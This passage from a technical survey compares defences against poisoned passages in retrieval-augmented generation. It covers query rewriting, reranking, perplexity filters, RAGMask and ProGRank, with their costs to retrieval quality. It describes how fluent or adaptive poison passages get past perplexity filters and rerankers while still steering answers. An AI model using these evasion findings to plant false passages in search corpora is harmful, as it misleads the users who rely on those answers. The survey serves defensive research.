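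The largest drop comes from a system that retrieves pairs of images and text. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) used GPT-4 to paraphrase the question five times and left the picture unchanged. On InfoSeek, one of two datasets, the weaker version of the attack fell from 0.97 to 0.79 on the paper's retrieval measure, and its answer attack success fell from 0.94 to 0.74. On the other dataset, it lost at most 0.01 on either measure. The stronger version stayed at 1.00 for retrieval on both datasets. The unchanged picture probably helped the attack, since the defence altered only the question.

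*UniC-RAG* (2025) studies poisoned passages that target many questions at once. For each of 100 groups of five similar questions, the attack aims one passage at the group's centre. On Contriever, the poison hit rate at 5 without a defence was 94% on Natural Questions, 84% on MS MARCO and 88% on a collection of 47.8 million Wikipedia passages. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased all the questions, both the poison hit rate and answer attack success stayed high. Contriever is an unusually easy target, so rewriting might help more with a cosine retriever whose embeddings are well spread.

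### Why some attacks fail after rephrasing

Rewording a question can stop an attack without changing what the retriever returns. *SilentRetrieval* counts an attack as persistent if the language model still endorses the false answer across three rephrasings of the question. On Natural Questions, 57.5% of attacks succeeded with the original wording and 38.9% persisted, so 32.3% of the successful attacks did not persist. With three other language models, this share was between 30% and 35%.

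A manual check of 200 of these failures found three main causes:

| Cause of failure | Share of the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| The rephrased query changed the retrieval results | 43.5% |
| The language model hedged its answer | 31.0% |
| Other passages outweighed the poison | 24.5% |
| Other causes and rounding | 1.0% |

Changed retrieval was the most common cause, but three rephrasings together produced it in only about 14% of the successful attacks (43.5% of 32.3%). If each rephrasing acts independently, a system that searches with one paraphrase would stop roughly 5% of otherwise successful attacks at the retrieval stage.

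Attacks are harder when one passage must cover several questions. The poison hit rate at 10 for *SilentRetrieval* fell from 84.6% to 76.3% when one passage had to cover two related questions, and to 58.4% when it had to cover five. Paraphrases of one question should be easier to cover because they are closer together than related questions.

### Searching with several wordings

One defence tested in *POISONCRAFT* (2025) has GPT-4o write five paraphrases of the query and searches with one picked at random. The attacker can't tell which wording the system will use, but for poison already in the collection, the expected hit rate is the average over the five paraphrases. Random choice therefore gives about the same protection as the single paraphrases that Zou and colleagues tested.

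Multi-query retrieval searches with several wordings of a query and merges the results, and its effect on poisoning depends on the merging rule. If the original query is one of the wordings and the system keeps every passage that ranks in the top five for any of them, the poison hit rate will be at least as high as for the original alone, and usually higher. If each of five wordings has a 70% chance of retrieving a poisoned passage, the combined rate is 70% when the same questions retrieve poison under every wording and 99.8% when the hits are independent.

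Reciprocal rank fusion can demote a poison passage that ranks first for one wording of the query and is missing from the other lists, just as it does in an ensemble of retrievers. But if the system merges the lists for the original query and four paraphrases, and the poison ranks first for the original and eighth for each paraphrase, the poison scores 0.075. A genuine passage with the same rank in all five lists would have to rank sixth or better to beat it. The vector calculation suggests that poison passages drop a few ranks much more often than they go missing from the lists.

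For ordinary search, fusion also limits the harm from a bad paraphrase. If a language model replaces a product name with a general term, the relevant passage may drop out of that paraphrase's results but still appear in the others. A system that searches only with the paraphrase would lose it. But fusion can lower Recall@k when several paraphrases drift towards the same wrong subject and outweigh the original query. Most of the delay comes from the language model, which must write the paraphrases before the search can start. The five searches can run in parallel, though they take five times the computation of one.

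### Checking the answers for agreement

*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to write ten differently worded versions of each question, then searches with these as well as the original. Large collections often state a fact in several places, so a reworded search may find a passage that the attacker has not altered. The attack in this study replaces names throughout whole Wikipedia pages and includes no text optimised for ranking.

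The system then must decide which answer to trust. Weller and colleagues compare each predicted answer with the passages retrieved for it and trust answers that appear there repeatedly, a method they call confidence from answer redundancy. Their baselines include a majority vote over the answers and a random pick. They report that the searches and this redundancy check together improve exact-match accuracy by nearly 20%.

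Running several searches may not keep a poison passage out, so the final answer can depend on how the results are checked. In an invented example, eleven searches each return ten passages. The same poison passage appears in six of the lists, and for each of those the answering model repeats its false answer, which no other passage contains. For the other five, the model gives the true answer, which four passages contain. A majority vote picks the false answer by six to five, while a rule that accepts only answers found in at least three different passages picks the true one.

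The rule fails if several passages also repeat the false answer. PoisonedRAG's five passages all state the same false answer, so that answer passes the check in any search that returns three of them. Pathmanathan and colleagues similarly argue that rewording handles weaker attackers but fails against PoisonedRAG, and that it also fails with robust retrievers that preserve a question's meaning across paraphrases. Better retrievers may therefore make rewording less useful as a defence. The method looks more promising against attacks that add a single passage per question, such as *SilentRetrieval*. The *SilentRetrieval* paper lists query augmentation with an answer check among the defences it did not test.

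The effect on clean collections is also unclear. Weller and colleagues score only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so their results can't show how often the extra searches turn a right answer into a wrong one. They count the extra model calls and searches but give no running times.

### Paraphrasing the stored passages

Query rewriting leaves the attacker's text unchanged. An operator can instead paraphrase the stored passages before the retriever encodes them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this as a baseline for RAGPart and RAGMask, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the paraphraser. Paraphrasing worked well against HotFlip triggers, whether they were in one place or spread through the document, since a language model restating a passage's meaning is unlikely to keep a string of unrelated words.

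The same baseline failed against query stuffing and AdvRAGgen because paraphrasing the query or the passage preserves its meaning, and a dense retriever ranks by meaning. A passage stuffed with the user's question still contains that question in other words after paraphrasing, so the retriever places both versions close to the query. AdvRAGgen passages are already paraphrases, with the subject of the query worked into fluent sentences, so paraphrasing them again keeps the content that made them rank highly.

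Zou and colleagues decided against paraphrasing the stored passages because of the computation required. At 100 words per passage, a language model would have to write about 270 million words to paraphrase the Natural Questions collection. Existing passages would need paraphrasing only once, and an operator could limit the work to text from untrusted sources. Unlike query rewriting, though, this method gives the paraphrasing model the attacker's text, and instructions hidden in a passage could influence the rewrite.

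Paraphrasing only the retrieved passages, just before they are passed to the language model, takes much less computation. In the *Confundo* experiment with Llama 3 8B, this lowered the answer attack success rate from 88% to 76%, and paraphrasing the question as well lowered it to 73%. Rewriting passages at this point cannot reduce the poison hit rate, because the retriever has already chosen them.

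## What the defences cost in retrieval quality

A retriever's score combines signals that are hard to fake with signals that an attacker can fake easily, and genuine passages benefit from both. A defence that gives the easily faked signals less weight lowers the ranking of poisoned passages, but it also discards some of the information the retriever used to rank ordinary passages. In the invented example below, the score is the sum of the two kinds of signal.

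| Passage | Hard to fake | Easy to fake | Full score | Easy part at half weight | Easy part ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the query | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Same subject, no answer | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| Poison | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Giving the easy part half weight puts all three passages in the right order. Ignoring it pushes the poisoned passage much further down but ranks the wrong genuine passage first. However, half weight is easier to beat, because an attacker who raises the easy part from 0.90 to 1.20 scores 0.70 and takes first place again.

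Vector length is an easy signal of this kind on Contriever, and so are the subject words that RAGMask strips from genuine passages.

A defence should not reduce retrieval quality if the signal it removes carries no information about relevance. For example, querybank normalisation slightly improved ordinary image search by demoting natural hubs. A rule can also leave quality unchanged if it acts only where there are no genuine passages, like a filter that removes vectors longer than the longest genuine one. A defence that reduces quality at some settings may have almost no effect on it at others. With 25-token spans and a threshold of 0.1, RAGMask cut the poison hit rate on FiQA from 95% to 22%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues measured 74% clean success with and without it.

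### Four defences under the same conditions

Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences on the same candidate passages, language models and scoring rules. GRADA rewards agreement between passages. GMTP masks the tokens that matter most to a passage's similarity score and uses a language model to check whether they look natural. The RAGuard in this comparison is the layered system that leaves out each passage in turn and tests what happens, not the fluency filter of the same name.

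The table averages results over three attacks, PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG. The last two optimise text against both the retriever and the language model. A language model judged whether each answer was the one the attacker intended. The clean score is word-overlap F1 on HotpotQA, exact match on Natural Questions and ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, on MS MARCO.

| Collection | Defence | Answer attack success | Accuracy under attack | Clean score | Seconds per query |
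|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.440 ± 0.026 | – |
| HotpotQA | GRADA | 8.1% | 28.6% | 0.251 ± 0.130 | 0.9 |
| HotpotQA | GMTP | 2.1% | 16.6% | 0.300 ± 0.078 | 14.7 |
| HotpotQA | RAGuard | 37.7% | 35.1% | 0.431 ± 0.013 | 110.2 |
| HotpotQA | ProGRank | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.304 ± 0.009 | 4.7 |
| Natural Questions | None | 75.6% | 16.5% | 0.175 ± 0.035 | – |
| Natural Questions | GRADA | 5.5% | 56.7% | 0.150 ± 0.070 | 1.1 |
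| Natural Questions | GMTP | 9.3% | 28.0% | 0.100 ± 0.000 | 17.8 |
| Natural Questions | RAGuard | 30.7% | 40.6% | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 148.7 |
| Natural Questions | ProGRank | 0.0% | 38.2% | 0.225 ± 0.106 | 4.9 |
| MS MARCO | None | 89.1% | 8.1% | 0.235 ± 0.017 | – |
| MS MARCO | GRADA | 2.7% | 42.6% | 0.251 ± 0.045 | 0.6 |
| MS MARCO | GMTP | 6.9% | 22.0% | 0.245 ± 0.012 | 11.3 |
| MS MARCO | RAGuard | 38.5% | 45.0% | 0.235 ± 0.018 | 95.6 |
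| MS MARCO | ProGRank | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.202 ± 0.101 | 4.6 |

On HotpotQA, ProGRank lowered the clean score from 0.440 to 0.304, a loss of almost a third, and GRADA lowered it to 0.251. RAGuard kept nearly all of the clean score but let through more than a third of the attacks. HotpotQA questions depend on more than one passage, so demoting any of them probably spoils the answer.

Answer attack success alone can make a defence look better than it is. GMTP had the second-lowest attack success on HotpotQA, but the system using it answered only 17% of questions correctly. The prompt instructed the language model to say when it couldn't find an answer in the passages, so a defence that removes too many passages still has low attack success.

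GRADA did better here than in its own test, where five of the ten passages were poison, perhaps because the 50 clean passages per question gave the genuine text enough links to outrank the poison.

The clean scores on the other two collections are too noisy to distinguish the defences. ProGRank scores 0.225 on Natural Questions, against 0.175 with no defence, but a single good run could account for the gain. Its spread of 0.106 is what two runs scoring 0.15 and 0.30 would give, and the undefended score fits two runs of 0.15 and 0.20.

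Some of the attack results may also rest on very few questions. When answers are scored right or wrong, the standard deviation follows from the average and the number of questions. Under PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, ProGRank's accuracy was 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.483, which matches three right answers out of ten. Four more of its accuracy figures also fit ten questions, while the undefended figures beside them fit between 23 and 100. The paper describes 80 test questions per collection, so the reporting is inconsistent. If the zeros for attack success also came from ten questions, they would be weak evidence, since a true success rate of 25% would produce no successes in ten tries about 6% of the time. ProGRank's average attack success on MS MARCO, measured by text matching, is also wrong. It is given as 3.3%, but the figures for the three attacks average 0.4%.

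None of the clean scores measures retrieval directly. A language model can answer some questions from memory, which hides a loss of relevant passages, and it can get others wrong even when given the right passage. Someone choosing a defence for a search engine would want nDCG@10 on the BEIR collections, but Yin and colleagues do not report it for any of the four defences.

### All the defences side by side

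The other defences come from separate studies, and the table gives one representative result for each. Arrows point from the undefended system's result to the defended system's, and dashes mark missing figures. Where a study did not use the poison hit rate, the cell gives the measure it used.

| Defence and study | Retriever and collection | Passages searched | Attack | Poison hit rate | Clean measure |
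|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap of 1.75, Zhong and colleagues | Contriever, Natural Questions | 2.7 million | HotFlip, 50 passages | at 20: 99.4% → 0.6% | top-20 accuracy 56.7% → 53.4% |
| Length filter, Ben-Tov and Sharif | Fine-tuned Contriever, MS MARCO | 8.8 million | GASLITE adapted to the filter, 10 passages per topic | at 10: 99.9% → 9.6% | no existing passage deleted |
| Querybank normalisation, Zhang, Suya and colleagues | ImageBind, images searched by caption | 5,000 | hub for captions with similar meaning | at 10: 100% → 99.0% | correct image first 48.4% → 49.9% |
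| RAGPart, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Multilingual E5, Natural Questions | 2.7 million | AdvRAGgen | 81% → 7% | clean success 94% → 76% |
| RAGMask, Pathmanathan and colleagues | Multilingual E5, Natural Questions | 2.7 million | AdvRAGgen | 81% → 4% | clean success 94% → 80% |
| ProGRank, Yin and colleagues | Three retrievers, Natural Questions | 50 per query, plus poison | three optimised attacks | at 50: – → about 30% | exact-match answers 0.175 → 0.225 |
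| Adversarial training, Li, Lupart and colleagues | SimLM, six test sets | 57,638 to 8.8 million | continuous-space attack | – | nDCG@10 up 0.002 |
| Combined adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues | E5, MS MARCO | 8.8 million | HotFlip, up to 512 edits | passage ranks first: 100% → 100% | nDCG@10 0.570 → 0.577 |
| RobustMask with 60% masking | BERT reranker, MS MARCO | a shortlist | query stuffing | passage enters top 10: 93% → 33% | MRR@10 0.343 → 0.341 |
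| Cross-encoder, tested in *SilentRetrieval* | – | – | fluent poison | at 10: 84.6% → 73.2% | – |
| GRADA, Zheng and colleagues | HotpotQA | 10 retrieved | PoisonedRAG, one passage | at 5: 100% → 19% | exact answers 64% → 50% |
| GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues | MS MARCO | 10 retrieved | PoisonedRAG, five passages | – | – |
| BM25 added to vectors, Thornton | Security Stack Exchange | 67,941 | pairs optimised for vectors | both in top 5: 38% → 0% | – |
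| Query rewriting, Zou and colleagues | Contriever, Natural Questions | 2.7 million | PoisonedRAG, copied question | share of top 5: 96% → 83% | – |

The table can't be used to rank the defences. The length cap looks better than RAGPart, for example, but the two were tested against different attacks. The cut-offs also range from 5 to 50, and GRADA faced only one poison passage, while GuardRAG faced five.

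Only four defences in the table have been measured both against poisoned passages and for their effect on ordinary retrieval in a collection of more than a million passages: the length cap, RAGPart, RAGMask and combined adversarial training. Of these, only the adversarially trained retriever was tested against an attack aimed at the defended model, and HotFlip succeeded against it every time.

Tran and colleagues list precision, recall, F1 and Recall@k as common measures of retrieval robustness, so two studies can follow common practice without reporting any of the same measures.

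### Whether scale buys back the loss

A larger model or more training data might make up for what a defence costs. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) showed that ordinary retrieval improves smoothly with model size. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, asked whether robustness does too. They fine-tuned English and Chinese retrievers of 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 query-passage pairs. For a model with f parameters, the test loss followed

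L(f) = (M / f)^μ + δ

where M, μ and δ are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, while δ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. If μ were 0.25, halving the first term would take a model 16 times as large. A similar formula described the effect of more training data.

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues mostly analysed robustness to unfamiliar material, which they measured on collections from other fields. Larger models improved ordinary quality more than robustness, while more training data improved robustness more. For the Chinese models, the floor was 0.96 on unfamiliar collections and 0.07 on familiar ones. The researchers attribute the higher floors on unfamiliar material to uneven labelling in those collections.

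They estimate that improving both by 10% over a 7-billion-parameter retriever would take a 175-billion-parameter model and ten times the training data. The largest fitted model has only 87 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates about 2,000-fold in model size and the exact numbers are unreliable.

The results for adversarial attacks are less encouraging. Ordinary models followed no clear trend with scale, and a precise scaling law appeared only after adversarial training. This agrees with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that newer and larger retrievers remained easy to poison. The scaling results come from ranking attacks, so they may not apply to inserted passages.

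Training method matters as well as model size. With size and data fixed, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues compared training methods and drew a Pareto frontier, the set of results where ordinary retrieval quality and robustness can each improve only at the expense of the other. Most common methods fell short of this frontier. Training on hard negatives, for example, favoured ordinary quality too heavily. The team's own method adjusts the balance between the two at each training step and made scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient within a certain range.

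The frontier helps explain why some adversarial training appears not to reduce retrieval quality. A retriever that starts below the frontier can improve in both robustness and quality, as E5 did under the combined training. Only a retriever already on the frontier must lose some of one to gain more of the other.

### Thirteen attacks and larger collections

Adding genuine text to a collection can reduce the effect of poisoned passages without any change to the retriever. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question-answering collections. They also built two expanded versions of each collection by adding passages that contain the correct answers.

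The table shows answer attack success on two original collections and their medium-sized expansions. The last column is an F1 score for how much of the poisoned passages the retriever returned on Natural Questions, where 1 is best for the attacker. For the last two attacks, success means the system refuses to answer.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Poison retrieved, Natural Questions |
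|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 62% → 11% | 81% → 20% | 0.96 → 0.48 |
| PoisonedRAG, optimised | 64% → 15% | 79% → 20% | 0.96 → 0.53 |
| Approximate greedy gradient descent | 51% → 4% | 82% → 3% | 0.78 → 0.20 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% → 14% | 100% → 10% | 0.86 → 0.07 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% → 50% | 99% → 47% | 0.95 → 0.40 |
| Jamming by instruction | 85% → 3% | 100% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.06 |
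| AgentPoison | 99% → 5% | 100% → 1% | 1.00 → 0.09 |

The added passages compete with poisoned passages for places in the top-k and give the language model evidence against the false answer. They cut the retrieval score of PoisonedRAG's copied-question version by about half and its answer attack success by more than four fifths. Accuracy under this attack rose from 27% to 65%.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues name CorruptRAG-AS as an attack that stays strong on the expanded collections. In these results, however, it drops to 14% and 10%, while the related CorruptRAG-AK remains strong, at about 50%. The paper may have confused the two names.

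An operator can't copy this experiment directly, because the researchers knew which questions the attacker would target. Adding correct passages for every possible question is impractical, and some facts have only one source. A defence such as GuardRAG may also delete the added passages if they paraphrase one another.

Overall, the seven defences made little difference. Those that adjust prompts or retrieval procedures helped against attacks that make the system refuse, but gave limited protection against attacks that plant a chosen answer. Methods that detect and remove poisoned passages had a negligible effect on most attacks. Hybrids of the two did best but were only partly effective.

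### When a defence pays for itself

Whether a loss of ordinary quality is worth accepting depends on how often users' queries are under attack. Write π for the share of queries that an attacker targets. A defence lowers clean success from c₀ to c₁ on all queries and the poison hit rate from h₀ to h₁ on the targeted ones. If one poison hit does as much harm as w queries without a relevant passage, the defence breaks even at

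π* = (c₀ − c₁) / (w · (h₀ − h₁))

The table applies this to Pathmanathan and colleagues' settings on FiQA, where clean success without a defence was 74% and the hit rate under AdvRAGgen was 95%. "Threshold" is RAGMask's δ.

| Defence | Clean success | Poison hit rate | Break-even share, w = 1 | Break-even share, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGMask, 25-token spans, threshold 0.1 | 74% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
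| RAGMask, 25-token spans, threshold 0.05 | 71% | 9% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| RAGMask, 25-token spans, threshold 0.01 | 66% | 6% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| RAGPart, five fragments in groups of three | 60% | 14% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| RAGPart, 20 fragments in one group | 21% | 1% | 56.4% | 5.6% |

Comparing with no defence overstates the benefit of the stricter RAGMask settings, because the loosest setting already removes most of the poison with no loss of clean success. Moving from a threshold of 0.1 to 0.05 lowers clean success by three points and prevents 13 points of poison hits, so it breaks even when 23% of queries are under attack, rather than the 3.5% found by comparing with no defence. Moving from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers clean success by five points and prevents only three points of poison hits. With w = 1, this second step would not be worthwhile even if every query were under attack, and with w = 10 it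 breaks even when 17% are.

The right value of w depends on what a poisoned passage does once retrieved. Gibberish that fills the results but almost never changes an answer does little harm beyond pushing out useful passages. A false dosage in a medical system could justify a w in the hundreds. If attackers target one query in a thousand, RAGMask at 0.05 beats no defence only when w is above 35, and RAGPart in groups of three does so only when w is above about 170.

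These thresholds also hold only if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. If an adaptive attack raised the hit rate under RAGMask at 0.05 from 9% to 60%, the break-even share with w = 1 would rise from 3.5% to 8.6%. The setting that doesn't reduce retrieval quality might then prevent very few attacks.

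## Fluent poison passages and the limits of similarity

Many of the defences described so far rely on poison passages being abnormal, such as having an unusually long vector or a score that depends on a few words. An attacker can remove the most visible sign, improbable text, by writing poison that reads like ordinary prose. A passage that simply gives a false answer to the user's question may show none of these signs.

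### Perplexity as a signal

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(w_i | earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A perplexity filter deletes passages above a chosen threshold.

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2. On Natural Questions, clean documents averaged 143, documents stuffed with the query 119, and documents written by their own attack, AdvRAGgen, 74. The perplexity of HotFlip text varied with the retriever it targeted, and the table lists the averages beside the undefended poison hit rates.

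| Retriever | HotFlip trigger in one place: perplexity | Hit rate | HotFlip trigger spread out: perplexity | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 87% | 1,827 | 85% |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 61% | 12,021 | 45% |
| GTE-large | 224 | 10% | 447 | 16% |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 18% | 392 | 15% |

A filter would easily separate the Contriever and ANCE passages from clean text. The E5 passages with the trigger in one place look more natural than clean documents, but they mostly failed as attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues do not report perplexity for the longer optimiser runs that succeeded.

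Query stuffing and AdvRAGgen worked on every retriever, and their passages had lower average perplexity than clean text. A perplexity threshold low enough to catch them would probably delete much of the collection. A filter could instead delete unusually predictable text, but this would also remove genuine passages written in plain or formulaic language.

Perplexity thresholds don't carry over from one study to another. *SilentRetrieval* used GPT-2 to measure an average perplexity of 28 for clean Natural Questions passages, a fifth of what Pathmanathan and colleagues measured with the same model and dataset. By their measurements, *SilentRetrieval*'s filter threshold of 50 would delete a typical clean document.

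Perplexity is also an average over the whole passage, so fluent text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If 90 tokens of a 100-token passage have a perplexity of 30 and the other ten have a perplexity of 10,000, the passage has a perplexity of 54. If half the tokens were gibberish, it would be 548. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the ten tokens but would also raise more false alarms, since names and numbers in ordinary text are improbable too.

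### What fluent attacks achieve

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three fluent variants of GASLITE on E5. One adds a fluency reward to the objective, another shortens the optimised part, and the third restricts the optimiser to tokens that are likely under GPT-2. They set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the 8.8 million genuine passages, so it deleted no clean text. The filter worked against ordinary GASLITE passages, but all three variants kept most of their success. Evading the vector-length filter had reduced the attack's success far more. The perplexity filter was lenient, however, because a single outlier set its threshold.

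AdvRAGgen trains a language model to paraphrase documents, rewarding similarity to the query and faithfulness to the original document, and penalising copying of the query's wording. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained it against Contriever only, yet its documents were retrieved for between 70% and 95% of queries across four retrievers and two collections. HotFlip passages rarely transfer between model families. A fluent paraphrase brings the document's meaning closer to the query's, and other retrievers also match on meaning.

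*SilentRetrieval* starts from a genuine passage that already ranks high for the target question. It adds a false claim and adjusts the wording so that the passage stays fluent and retrievable. With one poison passage per question, the poison hit rate at 10 on Contriever was 84.6% on a 361,000-passage Natural Questions collection and 81.3% on the full MS MARCO collection. The average perplexity on Natural Questions was 32.

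Requiring poison passages to be fluent reduces the attack's hit rate only modestly. With average perplexity held at 25, below that of clean text, the attack still reached the top ten for 76.3% of questions, compared with 87.9% at an average of 54. A stricter perplexity filter therefore gives limited extra protection while deleting more genuine passages.

The passages also transferred to retrievers not used in the attack, with hit rates of 72.8% on DPR, 67.3% on BGE, 61.4% on ColBERTv2, and 64.7% and 57.2% on two commercial embedding models.

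Ten human annotators also rated 600 documents. Their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 83.3% of passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between the *SilentRetrieval* and genuine passages could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

*SilentRetrieval* claims to be the strongest of the attacks it compares, but the comparison relies on re-implementations. Its version of GASLITE reached the top ten for only 76.8% of known questions on Contriever, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif's original, which had no fluency limit, did so for all of them. The comparison also omits Adversarial Decoding, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov's method for generating readable documents that serve an attacker's objective.

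### SilentRetrieval against reranking, hybrid search and filters

The table gives the results of the ranking defences on Natural Questions. The answering model read the top five passages. The adaptive attacks also optimised the reranker's score and, for the combined defence, a keyword score.

| Defence | Poison hit rate at 5 | Poison hit rate at 10 | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
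| BM25 combined with vectors | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Small cross-encoder | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Small cross-encoder, adaptive attack | – | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| BM25, vectors and cross-encoder | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| BM25, vectors and cross-encoder, adaptive attack | – | 71.6% | 44.1% |

The combined defence was the most effective, but poison passages still reached the answering model for more than half of the questions. The adaptive attack regained about half of the effectiveness lost to the reranker and a quarter of that lost to the combined defence, but it needed about three times as much computing time per passage.

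Larger rerankers helped somewhat. The hit rate at 10 fell from 73.2% with the 22-million-parameter model to 68.9% with a 33-million-parameter model and 68.4% with a 220-million-parameter one. Neither larger model was tested against the adaptive attack.

Filters caught few of the passages. The table shows the share of poison that each filter detected.

| Filter | Zhong and colleagues' attack | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | *SilentRetrieval* |
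|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Distance from typical embeddings | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The study does not report how many clean passages each filter deletes, but the number can be estimated for the perplexity filter. The 95th percentile for clean Natural Questions passages was 48.6, so a threshold of 50 flags just under 5% of them, or up to 18,000 passages in this collection. A filter that deletes 8.7% of the poisoned passages and nearly 5% of the clean ones is hardly better than deleting passages at random. The two learned detectors look more useful, but we can't tell how much more without their false-positive rates.

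Outside the ranking stage, having the model answer from each of the five passages separately and taking a majority vote lowered answer attack success from 57.5% to 38.2%. The one poisoned passage still often won the vote against four clean ones, which suggests that many of the clean passages did not contain the answer.

### The argument from relevance

Fluent attacks still change a passage to raise its retrieval score. Plain falsehoods, such as a passage that names Berlin as the capital of France, need no such changes, so Pathmanathan and colleagues leave them to the generation stage. The Berlin passage is on the right subject and reads like an answer, so a retriever that scored relevance perfectly would rank it as high as a true one.

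The argument holds for a score that measures only relevance, but a retriever's score can measure more than that. An encoder that has read many texts about France may place "capital of France" closer to "Paris" than to "Berlin", and Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest strengthening this effect by training on more hard negatives. This could work for facts that are common in the training data, but it can't work for a company's new telephone number or last week's court ruling. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear gain when they trained a retriever against false rewrites.

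The language model also needs the least protection on questions about well-known facts. In about 18% of the cases where *SilentRetrieval* failed to change the answer, the question concerned an established fact, such as the speed of light, and the model's own knowledge overrode the passage.

A system can sometimes detect signs of such poison before the model generates an answer. If one retrieved passage gives Berlin as the answer and another gives Paris, the conflict is visible as soon as the search ends. But to tell which passage is false, the system needs other sources or some knowledge of who wrote each passage.

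The argument covers only part of the poison in the literature. The table sorts passages by what earns them their rank.

| Poison passage | On topic without added help? | What raises the score | Trace in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic message with an optimised trigger | no | the trigger | improbable words, sometimes a long vector |
| Off-topic message with the question copied in | no | the copied question | almost complete word overlap with the query |
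| Off-topic document paraphrased towards the query (AdvRAGgen) | no | a few sentences about the query's subject | score falls when the text is split or masked |
| Genuine passage with a false claim (*SilentRetrieval*) | mostly | the subject and adjusted wording | weak statistical traces |
| False answer written for the question | yes | the subject | none |

RAGPart and RAGMask cut AdvRAGgen's hit rate to 14% or less, even though its text is more fluent than clean documents. Fluent text gets past filters that check wording, but an off-topic document still needs an abnormal score to rank for the query. This matters because many attackers want to promote something unrelated to the search. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants a product to appear for queries it doesn't match.

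### Competing with genuine passages

Even a perfectly relevant lie must outrank enough genuine passages to enter the top-k. Suppose that m genuine passages answer a question and an attacker adds a false ones that are just as good a match, so that every order of the m + a passages is equally likely. For m of at least k, the chance that at least one false passage reaches the top-k is

1 − C(m, k) / C(m + a, k)

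For k = 5, this gives the following poison hit rates.

| Genuine passages that answer the question | One false passage | Five false passages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 45% | 92% |
| 50 | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 5% | 22% |

Competition from genuine passages protects popular subjects against a single poison passage but does little for questions with only a few good sources. The model overstates this protection, because an attacker who knows the question can write a passage that matches it more closely than genuine passages, which were written without that question in mind.

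The experiments are consistent with this. Zou and colleagues' plain false answers reached the top five about half the time on Natural Questions and nearly always on HotpotQA. In *SilentRetrieval*, adding a false claim to a genuine passage without adjusting its wording put it in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% for the full attack. The *SilentRetrieval* result should be read with caution. The attack starts with the top-ranked passage and searches for wording more similar to the question, so the reworded passage should almost always stay in the top ten before the claim is added. It did so for only 84.6% of questions, and adding the claim left the figure exactly the same.

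Ben-Tov and Sharif's plain advertisement for an invented phone brand never reached the top ten. It faced more competition, since about 115,000 passages contained words associated with the iPhone. But the advertisement praised the phone in general terms and did not answer shoppers' questions, so the result does not show how a false passage written to answer them would rank. Passage counts also explain only part of a brand's visibility. OnePlus appeared for 16% of the queries with 77 passages, while Xiaomi appeared for 7.5% with 212.

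The size of the collection matters less than the number of passages on the same subject. *SilentRetrieval*'s hit rate at 10 was 86.4% among 100,000 passages, 79.3% among 5 million and 74.2% among 21 million, with the two larger collections tested on a sample of 1,500 questions. The hit rate fell by only 12 points, presumably because most of the added Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues kept far more poison out of the results by adding passages with correct answers. As *SilentRetrieval*'s collection grew, its answer attack success fell faster than its hit rate, from 59.8% to 41.5%, so better genuine passages may have helped the language model even where the poison stayed in the results.

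### Machine-written text

Language models write most fluent poison, which may help it rank highly. Researchers have reported since 2023 that neural retrievers can rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, an effect called source bias. The attack results are consistent with source bias but don't establish it. AdvRAGgen had a higher hit rate than query stuffing on all four retrievers and both collections, although its training discouraged it from copying the query. The largest gap was 95% to 45%, for E5 on FiQA. But the training also rewarded similarity to the query, which could explain the whole difference. A fairer test would have a language model paraphrase genuine passages with no retrieval objective, then compare the ranks of the paraphrases and the originals.

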